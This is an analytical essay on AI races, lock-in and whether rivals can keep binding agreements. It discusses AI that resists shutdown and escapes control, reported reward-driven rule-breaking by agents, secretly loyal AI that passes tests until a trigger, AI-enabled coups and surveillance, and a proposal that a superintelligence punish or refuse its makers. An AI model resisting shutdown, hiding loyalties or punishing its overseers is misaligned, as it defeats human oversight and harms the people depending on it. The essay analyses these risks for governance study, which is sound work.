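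Writers on the race often say that "someone" will win without specifying what sort of actor. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, covers the possibility that a company, a country or a coalition of countries builds AGI first. A state is the most natural winner because it has an army, can restrict exports, and can take over the data centres on its territory.

A company has none of these powers and depends on a government to let it operate and obtain electricity and chips. Forethought still calls it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, though it considers this less likely than a country doing so. Such a company would have to win over its own government, deceive it or seize control of it. Who needs to sign an agreement depends on whether the winner would be a company or a country. An agreement between the US and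 Chinese governments would be of little use if the winner were a company that had taken control of one of them, and an agreement among companies could fail as soon as a government nationalised one.

A race might also have no winner, because the AI escapes human control. Rendall and colleagues count this as the third danger of a race, along with losing it and provoking a war. They worry that AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, and would resist being switched off because a shutdown would prevent them from achieving almost any goal. They point to evidence that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, including the investigations of OpenAI's agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though this figure does not measure whether such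 AI would succeed in taking power.

A small lead in an AI race becomes decisive only if progress is extremely fast, but such progress leaves developers little time to check what they have built, so they may lose control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AI might improve itself explosively, but they doubt that this would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because a person or group has that advantage only if they control the AI. Suppose a race without a binding agreement has a 50 per cent chance of producing AI that could dominate everyone, and its makers would keep control of such AI half the time. The chance of a human winner is then 25 per cent, so someone who cited the 50 per cent figure to argue for an agreement would be claiming twice the actual risk of rule by a human winner.

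The other 25 per cent can still count in favour of binding. An AI system that nobody could switch off might pursue its goals for a very long time, which would be a lock-in that no human had chosen. A comparison of lock-in risks should include this outcome as well as rule by a human winner, which brings the total back up to as much as 50 per cent. The danger also remains if premise 2 is false, since several closely matched rivals could each lose control of their own systems. This would harm any of them, so even bitter enemies have a reason to restrain one another.

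This supports binding only if a binding specification would keep AI under control, and a proof that a system meets its specification is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. Less drastic measures might also reduce the risk. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy's bombs to go off by accident or on a rogue officer's orders. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, and a state could do that without an agreement.

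## How a dominant developer or state could make its control last

A race winner that dominated everyone could still lose control within a generation, as many conquerors have. Premise 3 of the argument from the race is that AI would let a winner avoid this, and that the winner would choose to. Researchers have worked out the claim about ability in much more detail than the claim about motive.

### What a lasting regime needs

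*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman and published by Forethought, makes the fullest case that such control could last. MacAskill's claim about institutions that last for millions of years rests on an earlier version of the paper. Such an institution, which could be a government, a company or some new body, would have to preserve its goal, pursue that goal faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting the institution.

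Written goals are hard to preserve because a text leaves so much out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented last year. An institution with AGI could train an AI to understand what its founders wanted, let it question them about a wide range of unusual cases, and store it along with the written goals. When officials met a case that nobody had foreseen, they could start a fresh copy and ask it.

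With digital storage, an institution can also correct nearly all copying errors. Suppose it keeps several copies of a record and trusts the majority, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption. The majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. The errors have to be independent, so the institution would have to keep its copies far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteorite could damage them all.

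Carrying out the goal is harder. Every past ruler has had to rely on soldiers and officials with wishes of their own. AI could do their work, but only if someone solves the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it, and Finnveden and colleagues expect that if it stays unsolved, misaligned AI will probably end up in charge. But they argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than a company in a competitive market. It would need only roughly human-level AI, and it could use slow and costly safety methods because it could forbid anyone to build faster systems without them. It could also tolerate small errors. An AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for example, would not need to judge every borderline case as the institution's founders would, as long as it stopped flagrant violations.

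A loyal AI might not stay loyal, because it has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns could change its goals. To guard against this, the institution could frequently reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested state. Where a job required long experience, fresher copies could supervise the experienced ones. For important decisions, the institution could brief many copies in different ways and have them vote.

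However, testing could miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. To catch such an AI, the testers would have to read its intentions from its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such transparency would eventually achieve it.

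If an argument repeatedly changed its AI systems' conclusions, the institution could block their access to it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technological development altogether. Even incoherent values could survive if nobody was allowed to examine them. Such a society might last for millions of years on Earth, but if it stopped developing technology too early, it could not leave before the planet became uninhabitable.

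The institution would also have to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that there is about a one in 10,000 chance of a natural disaster ending human civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. AI systems with nuclear power and scattered backups could last longer, because they do not need food and could keep running if dust from an asteroid impact blocked sunlight for a few years.

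AI surveillance would protect the winner from human enemies. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, using AI to watch one person full-time would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everybody would cost several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years later the annual cost per person would be between $300 and $15,000. A winner would probably not need to watch everyone that closely, only enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a world where one institution runs everything.

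Between them, these measures would remove the main causes of instability in past governments.

| Cause of instability | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A single power that governs the whole world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders brought new ideas to the Soviet Union and communist China | AI officials that do not age, and perhaps longer human lives |
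| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn, or nothing left to invent |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers stage a coup, or let one happen | AI soldiers and police that stay loyal |

Stopping rulers from aging may prolong their control less than we would expect. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. An ageless ruler can still lose a war or face a mutiny. Loyal AI forces would prevent a mutiny but would not protect the regime from a stronger enemy.

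Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that has no foreign enemies and already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. They claim only that such an institution could be stable, and accept that perhaps almost nobody would build one whose goals its founders could never change. They are confident that it could preserve its goals and prevent disruption, but less confident that it would carry out those goals faithfully, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They therefore give good support to the claim that a winner could entrench itself if premise 2 is true, but say much less about whether it would.

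A winner would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines a world government whose leaders are sure of only ten years in power. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and then use the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power keeps falling. Rulers who face a 10 per cent risk each term have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

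### An edge abroad is also an edge at home

If a state controlled an AI system, the people giving it orders would be particular officials, executives and engineers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if a system allowed a state to overpower all other states, it would also allow the few people in charge of it to overpower the rest of their own country. A successful coup, whether by the management of one company, the head of a government project or part of the security services, would become far more likely.

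Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to join them, or at least to stay in barracks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen once AI could replace those soldiers. A head of state could openly deploy systems that obey him personally. The leaders of an AI company could make military robots secretly loyal to them, and the robots would pass every security test and act on that loyalty only later. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks until they were strong enough to take over. Davidson and his co-authors think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best ones.

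A race makes such precautions harder, because it rewards speed and secrecy. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligent system to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a soldier should, so it would need principles that override its operators' instructions. Working out those principles takes time and public scrutiny. Even with such principles, they doubt that any institution could restrain so much power, in which case the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism". Some people want America to win the race in order to save liberal democracy, but winning could therefore end it.

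Their argument is conditional on superintelligence giving its first owner a decisive military advantage. They assume this to show that anyone who wants to race for that reason should also worry about their own government. Even if the assumption holds, a weapon that is decisive against foreign armies might be of little use at home. Hydrogen bombs, for example, would destroy the capital that a general was trying to take over. But AI that can watch people, persuade them and command drones could be used much more selectively. Requiring many people's consent before the system acts would be a better protection. If the courts, the legislature and the armed forces each held a key, a plotter would have to win over all of them.

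Rulers can also entrench themselves at home without gaining power abroad. MacAskill points out that one country could bind its own military and police AI to a fixed constitution while other powers remained independent. An agreement that only stopped the great powers from attacking one another would leave each of them free to do this.

### The same enforcement for a winner and for a treaty

The verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' design checks a system against whatever specification somebody gives it. Engineers would need much the same methods to prove that a robot army will never fire on unarmed civilians as to prove that it will never disobey the president. So better tools for binding AI by agreement could also help a winner enforce rules that nobody else had agreed to.

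MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make its constitution permanent. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the text, then build all military and police systems to obey that AI. It would store copies of the AI in many places and occasionally reload the original to check whether the working versions had drifted. This would be like the US Supreme Court being able to consult James Madison in person. Two countries could enforce a treaty in almost the same way, but each would also need to be able to verify that all the other's military and police AI obeys the treaty.

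| | A winner's specification | A shared specification |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The winner alone | The parties, by negotiation |
| Who can change it | The winner, or nobody if the winner gives up that power | Those whom the amendment rule names |
| Who can see it | Those whom the winner chooses | At least all the parties, since each has to check the others |

A winner could keep its AI specification secret, so citizens would not know which orders its AI police would refuse. Parties to a treaty have to show one another the text and enough of their systems to prove they comply. But they don't have to show anyone else, so two autocrats could sign a treaty and keep it secret from their subjects.

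A shared specification can be harder to change than a winner's own rules, because two signatories with vetoes may never agree on an amendment, while a ruler who keeps the right to amend the rules can do so quickly. But the treaty prevents either party from changing the specification against the other's wishes. Under a winner's rule, the text might change often, but only the winner would have any say.

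Either kind of regime could leave room for revision. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that allows change only through a few processes its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection, and resists all others, including revolution.

An AI-enforced treaty and a winner's constitution would rely on very similar technology, so neither side of the dispute can assume that it would work for only one of them. An opponent of binding who fears that nobody could ever escape a treaty cannot also reject premise 3 by arguing that AI enforcement is unreliable. A defender of binding who expects a winner's constitution to last for a million years should accept that a treaty could last that long too. The winner's task is somewhat easier, because it can inspect all its own systems and does not have to satisfy a suspicious rival.

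### Whether a winner would use the power

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that people who could entrench themselves would try, because people have often tried before. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 people to eradicate the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Her religious settlement did not survive her death, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. AI might allow a ruler to prevent that kind of reversal.

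A developer or state could want lasting control for ordinary reasons. Almost any goal is easier to pursue with power, and a liberal government might think it reckless to risk being replaced by fascists one day. Self-preservation alone could be enough. Finnveden and colleagues note that if AI greatly accelerated technology and politics, a human ruler might live through decades' worth of wars and upheavals in a year or two. Even someone who only wanted to die peacefully in office would then need an exceptionally stable regime. Longer lifespans would give rulers more years of power to protect.

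Still, some winners might show restraint. Advanced AI could make them so rich that giving everyone else a comfortable life would cost them little. Most people seem to feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, so a fairly ordinary person with good advice might use enormous power kindly. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions how much the winner's identity would matter after aligned AI had transformed the world, though its author cares a lot about the relative power of Xi Jinping, Mark Zuckerberg and Joe Biden today.

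A restrained winner could go further and plan to share control. It could use its dominance to stop anyone else from seizing power, give humanity as long as it needed to debate the future, and then hand authority to a body that represented everyone. This is conceivable, since the United States did not try to conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons.

But a plan like this depends on the winner's continuing goodwill, and nobody else could hold the winner to it. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a victorious democracy's survival would rest on the "goodwill and competence" of the few people who controlled its AI. MacAskill expects people who seek and obtain that much power to be more narcissistic, manipulative, psychopathic and sadistic than most. Even a decent ruler might get worse, because people often improve their moral views when they have to defend them, and a dictator need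 never listen to critics.

Restraint also has to last, because a ruler who declines to entrench himself leaves the choice to his successors, and the first to choose entrenchment decides for everyone after him. If each of twenty successive rulers had a 5 per cent chance of choosing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 per cent. A winner could avoid this only by giving up its dominance so completely that no successor had the choice. That would be quite close to what a bargain would have required before the race ended, except that the winner would have set the terms.

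### Lock-in without a single ruler

Hanson is sceptical of the whole scenario. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he objects that MacAskill conflates takeover with the evolutionary selection of values, and argues that immortality is not enough to explain a takeover or keep values stable. Until recently biologists thought bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete with one another. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values change. Software does not age, but it still stops working properly. Hanson concludes that MacAskill must be relying on a sudden takeover by one rapidly improving AI, which Hanson considers unlikely.

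Hanson's objection is a good reply to anyone who infers stable values from immortality, but Finnveden and colleagues do not make that inference. Software usually decays because people alter it or the systems around it, and an institution that kept restoring tested copies in an environment it controlled could prevent both. Hanson's examples show how unusual such an institution would have to be. A firm that reset its staff every week and banned new ideas would soon go bankrupt unless it had no competitors. His doubt about stable values therefore depends largely on the doubt that any institution could be that dominant.

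Evolutionary selection could lock in the world's values without a dominant power. For example, if AI systems competed without limit, those that worked all the time and wanted nothing else might crowd out the rest. MacAskill wants institutions to restrain such competition while humanity reflects on its values. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to do this could lock in the world's values too, and probably sooner than competition would.

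Rivalry could also freeze the distribution of power. MacAskill argues that if defence became much easier than attack and remained so, the initial division of territory could last indefinitely, because nobody could take territory by force. He thinks this might happen in space. The sun probably puts out enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first could keep them. If governments auctioned them instead, whoever was richest at the time would have the advantage.

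Something similar could happen on Earth. Nuclear deterrence, if it holds as Fearon expects, would protect every nuclear-armed regime from foreign conquest. If those regimes also had AI forces that never mutinied, several could become permanent within their own borders. In that case, refuting premise 2 would not be enough to restore the open future that opponents of binding hope for.

Such a stalemate may well not last. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. European states fought one another for centuries, and most now cooperate in the European Union, so a long rivalry can end without conquest. Rivals also influence each other by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. A regime would still depend on its officials' faith unless AI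 ran it entirely.

A single dominant regime could deliberately suppress new weapons and ideas, whereas lock-in among rivals would require them to stay evenly matched with no one enforcing the balance. A plural outcome is therefore less likely to end in lock-in than rule by a winner, but it still could, and a fair comparison between racing and binding should include both risks.

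## Why rivals may fail to reach or keep an agreement

An agreement can prevent rule by a race winner only if rivals reach it, and start to enforce it, before anyone has won. Premise 4 of the argument from the race is that they can. The simplest reason to believe it is that both sides would gain. Conflict uses up or destroys things the rivals could have shared, so there should be some division that each prefers to fighting. Yet states often fight, and the study of war now starts from this puzzle. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that in widely used textbooks, the view of war as a failure of bargaining has displaced the older theory that states simply seek victory.

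### Why a good deal can fall apart

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational states miss a deal they would both prefer to war for one of two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to bluff about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one state would have reason to break the deal later and the other can foresee this.

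A commitment problem can arise even between well-informed rivals who bear each other no malice. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The prospect of losing future cooperation often deters cheating, but it doesn't deter a gunslinger whose victim would be too dead to retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would leave rivals almost as unable to retaliate.

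The same logic can lead a declining state to attack a rising one. Fearon thinks the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, rather than a later attack, as is usually assumed. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without invading anyone, a stronger Russia could push much harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. Russia had a reason to promise restraint, but such a promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fearon claims only that this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it alone caused the First World War.

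*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. It argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A government could have reason to attack if it expects its rival to demand more once it is far stronger, even if it does not suspect the rival of planning a conquest.

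### How large a shift in power breaks a deal

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that several kinds of commitment problem all arise from large, rapid shifts in power. The simplified example below is based on his and Fearon's models.

Two states are dividing something worth 1. One of them would win a conflict today with probability *p*, but its rival is growing, so that probability will later fall to *p* − *d*. The future has weight *w* and the present has weight 1 − *w*. A conflict takes *c* from each side and settles the division for good.

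If the declining state fights now, it can expect *p* − *c*. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it for the present is everything, which is worth 1 − *w*. Later, the rival could get 1 − *p* + *d* − *c* by fighting and will not settle for less, so the declining state can count on at most *p* − *d* + *c*. The best possible peace is therefore worth (1 − *w*) + *w*(*p* − *d* + *c*). Fighting is better than this, and no peaceful deal holds, if

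*w*·*d* > (1 − *w*)(1 − *p*) + *c* + *w*·*c*

When *p* is 0.5, *w* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.24, so the threshold for *d* is about 0.27. A state with an even chance today would rather fight than let its chance fall below about 23 per cent, even if its rival offered it everything in the meantime.

Powell's argument covers war and any other wasteful use of power by which a side can secure the share it expects, such as a coup. In a dispute over AI, this might be a campaign of sabotage or a decision to abandon talks and race at full speed, as long as it settled which side won.

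The result depends heavily on how much a conflict harms each side. If the harm is 0.25 instead of 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.58, and a state's chance cannot fall by that much if it starts at 50 per cent. Nuclear weapons may therefore help great powers to keep a bargain by making war ruinous. But sabotage and racing look much less harmful than war, and leaders who see them that way may still find no deal worth keeping.

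War becomes more likely when the states care more about the future. Raising *w* from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.21, because the declining state's losses lie in the future. Tingley, a political scientist who has studied such bargaining experimentally, likewise argues that war becomes more likely when the parties expect to keep dealing with each other, contrary to the usual view that a long future encourages cooperation.

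The speed at which power shifts also matters. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that itself brings military strength. The weaker state never fights as long as each concession changes the odds only slightly, even though every concession invites another demand. War can break out when a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass, would change the odds sharply. Powell adds that this change has to be fairly large if fighting destroys a fixed share of what is at stake. By analogy, rivals could probably keep adjusting an agreement while AI improved in small steps, but they would find it much harder if one side were about to automate its research and leap ahead.

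### A limit on power has to come early

A binding specification could remove the commitment problem by limiting *d*. Suppose that without one, the declining state's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 10 per cent. It would then fight now, and each side would expect a payoff of 0.40. If a specification limited the fall to 20 percentage points, a peaceful deal could give the declining state as much as 0.46 and the rising state at least 0.54, so both would do better than by fighting.

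The rising state would give up part of its future strength, which governments seldom like to do. But Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by limiting its new power if this prevents an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that acquired territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes they did. A limit on power is also easier to believe than a promise of good behaviour. Inspectors might be able to check that a state has not acquired the chips or AI systems that would make it much stronger, but nobody can check today how a much stronger state will behave in ten years.

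This works only if enforcement starts before the shift. If two governments sign today, but the shift comes in one year and the monitoring equipment takes two, the limit will still be only a promise when the shift comes. Once the rising state has overtaken its rival, it has little reason to let anyone switch the equipment on. Until the equipment is ready, the parties would need a stopgap, such as inspectors who count chips by hand or an arrangement that lets each side destroy the other's computing hardware.

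Enforcement also has to be cheap enough to continue. In a separate model, Powell shows that a state may choose war even when it could deter its enemy indefinitely, because paying for deterrence year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. An AI agreement that required costly surveillance of every data centre might similarly tempt rivals to try to win the contest outright.

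### Lasting terms are harder to agree on

States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and there are usually many possible deals. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) models this in two phases. The states first bargain over terms, then carry out the deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Fearon argues that a deal is easier to enforce when the states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheater has more to lose. Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is more likely for this reason. But a long relationship can also make the deal harder to reach, because each side will bargain harder, and wait longer, over terms it will have to live with for decades.

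The longer an agreement lasts, the more reason each side has to hold out for better terms. Suppose a government could get terms worth an extra 2 units a year by holding out, but would lose 10 units from the delay. The better terms would bring in only 6 units over a three-year agreement, so it should sign, but 60 over a thirty-year agreement, so it should hold out. If its rival makes the same calculation, neither signs. Delay is particularly dangerous in a race because it uses up the time in which a limit on power could still do some good.

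An agreement may be easier to reach if it can be amended, because negotiators who know they can reopen the terms in five years have less reason to fight over every clause. But amendable terms also make each side less sure of keeping the protection it agreed to.

The inequality gives a rough idea of how much assurance is lost. If each year counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, the period after a five-year term has 77 per cent of the total weight, and the period after a thirty-year term has 21 per cent. Suppose the fixed term is treated as the present, *p* stays at 0.5 and *c* at 0.1, and the limit on power might lapse when the term ends. With a five-year term, an expected fall of more than about 38 percentage points would stop the declining state from signing. With a thirty-year term, no fall would be large enough to do so. The longer term only postpones the problem, because the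 period afterwards regains most of the weight as the end of the term approaches.

Some amendments weaken the parties' assurance less than others. If the parties can revise which uses of AI are acceptable but cannot easily lift the limit on how far one may outgrow the other, they keep most of the assurance and still have less to argue about when they first negotiate.

### Signing before anyone knows who will win

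As Forethought's arithmetic showed, fair terms are easier to accept early, before anyone knows who will win. Negotiators at that stage may well also agree to procedures that protect the weaker party, since they don't know whether their country will be ahead or behind in five years and are as likely to need the protection as to resent it.

However, uncertainty helps only if both sides are uncertain in the same way. Suppose each privately thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is at stake by fighting. Each will then demand at least 60 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon gives the example of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia rejected them because it thought Japan too weak to fight. The Japanese government knew it was stronger than Russia believed,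 because it had excellent intelligence and had recently reformed its army. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

If an AI developer showed a rival government that its unreleased model could break into that government's military networks, the government would learn which weaknesses to repair. The developer may therefore keep this ability secret, and the government may continue to overestimate its own chances and demand too much in negotiations.

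More information does not always lead to peace. Most theories that explain war by private information imply that states would settle if they knew everything about each other, but Powell objects that this does not fit the Second World War. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, the British government became more certain of his aims and concluded that it could not accommodate him. If AI rivals have a serious commitment problem, inspections and frank talks may reveal the problem but not solve it.

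### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that no state would keep to one, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this claim with a model of two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May that has not been peer reviewed. A moratorium is simpler than the full bargain that supporters of a binding agreement have in mind, so states that could not keep a moratorium could hardly keep that bargain.

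Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer harm *C*, which can be greater than 1. A state that races is more likely to beat a rival that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control.

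When *C* is low, both states race. When it is very high, each pauses regardless of what the other does. In between, evenly matched rivals each prefer to pause if and only if they expect the other to pause too. When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses out of caution while its rival races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

Their formulas give the following thresholds for *C*, above which neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

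| Situation | Threshold for *C* |
|---|---|
| Even rivals, winner takes all, fairly predictable race | 1.6 |
| The same, but with a less predictable race | 0.8 |
| The same as the first, but with a winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The same as the first, but one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause | 3.6 |

Unpredictability helps because it reduces the reward for racing while a rival pauses. In the first case, a state that races against an equal rival that has paused raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but in the second only to 68 per cent. Roussel and colleagues describe the unpredictability as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but mathematically it is uncertainty about who would win, which is another reason to negotiate early. The threshold in the last case is high because the trailing state is likely to lose if both pause, so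 it needs a much greater fear of catastrophe before it will give up the chance to overtake.

Even past the threshold, two governments could both prefer a mutual pause and still race because neither trusted the other. That can happen over a wide range in the first case, where a mutual race also remains stable until *C* reaches about 8.9.

The model is simplified, as the paper acknowledges. It has only two states, which choose once and agree on the size of *C*. According to the paper, more players would probably leave less room for a moratorium. The model also treats each state as a single actor, although a ruling party may care more about the next election than about national survival. The 15 per cent risk is an assumption based on AI researchers' guesses in surveys.

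A more worrying simplification is that pausing removes all the danger and has no drawbacks of its own. If both states pause, each has the same chance of winning as before, and the winner then gets perfectly safe superintelligence. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades without solving the problem of control, which would make it less attractive to governments.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government values avoiding a catastrophe 1.6 times as much as winning. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and even they describe current geopolitics as competitive. The model is a counterexample to the claim that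 self-interest always favours racing, but whether self-interest favours a pause today depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

### What inspectors could check

If two governments want an agreement but keep racing because they mistrust each other, compliance checks could make one possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could check each other's compliance, assuming that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. States could start using some methods almost immediately, while others need years of research.

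| Question | What could start soon | What needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the AI chips? | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Chips that report their own location and resist tampering |
| Is anyone using them for a large training run? | Limits on data connections between groups of chips | Secure processors that monitor each chip, and data centres that both sides trust |
| Is this the model that the developer really uses? | Basic secure computing on existing chips | Protection against a determined state, and better tests |

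One proposal is to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. Inspectors would first establish where the chips were, then make sure that none left without their knowledge. A promising way to control how the chips are used is to connect, say, 128 of them to one another at high speed but give the group a slow link to the outside. The group could then answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not efficiently join a big training run spread over many sites.

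Stronger methods would use a secure processor beside each chip to record what the chip was doing, or even restrict which other chips it could work with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Inspectors could also rerun samples of a developer's declared work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak their secrets, which is hard for hostile governments to arrange. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers require no new technology.

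A cheating state could split a forbidden training run between many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too. Monitoring also gets harder each year, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same number of chips.

These methods mostly check how much computing a country does and would not show whether its AI obeys a safety specification. Scher and Thiergart would ideally like governments to approve each advanced system based on a documented argument that it is safe. They discuss limits on training instead because they think AI safety is too poorly understood to work out such a scheme. The first agreement rivals could enforce would therefore probably limit chips and training runs and leave most of the specification for later. That might limit the shift in power, but it would do little to settle what AI may be used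 for.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. This gives good reason to think that technology alone need not prevent an agreement. But they assume strong political support from the start, including a willingness to let foreign inspectors into data centres, so their study is not evidence that governments will accept the inspections.

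### Whether a rival would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would welcome an AI treaty because it intends to break it. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think the treaty would bind only the United States and its allies, where domestic law would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They add that a slowdown suits a country that is behind. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for this outcome, in which the leader pauses while its rival races.

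They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible. The same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They believe that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected either. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, and that they edited it.

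They are right about rules on how people use a model, since counting hardware can't reveal whether someone used a model to write a fraudulent email. They are less convincing about limits on computing, because their own policy of denying China advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access requires tracking much the same equipment that treaty inspectors would count. They admit that the present controls leak. Singapore has charged three men over a scheme that allegedly concealed the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a review of public tenders found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Chips that are too hard to trace for a treaty would also be hard to trace for an embargo. An embargo doesn't need China's consent, but a treaty would put inspectors inside the data centres.

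The difference between the two legal systems is a more serious problem. An American company that secretly broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, press reports and resignations, while a Chinese company acting on the Party's orders would risk much less. The same obligations could therefore restrain American companies more than Chinese ones. An agreement that relied mainly on whistleblowers would favour China, so inspections would have to be good enough to catch violations that no local court or newspaper would expose.

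Dodge and Hochberg offer little evidence about what China's leaders intend for AI. They infer those intentions from China's record on trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties. They also do not consider how Beijing would respond if their policy succeeded. A deliberate effort to widen America's lead would reduce China's future power, and by Fearon's reasoning, a state that foresees such a decline has a motive to act before it happens.

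### Agreeing in advance to punish defection

Detecting a violation does little good if nobody responds. Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce the treaty. Enforcement would be harder in an AI race, because a rival that cheated successfully might soon be too powerful to punish.

In the October 2026 blog post *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) suggests that the AI itself could punish those who break an AI treaty. He proposes a widely endorsed public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking such a treaty should lose more than they gained. Future systems would learn of the agreement from their training data. Anyone thinking of cheating would then face a dilemma. A superintelligence that shared ordinary human values would understand treachery and might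 refuse to reward its makers, or punish them, while building one without those values would be reckless.

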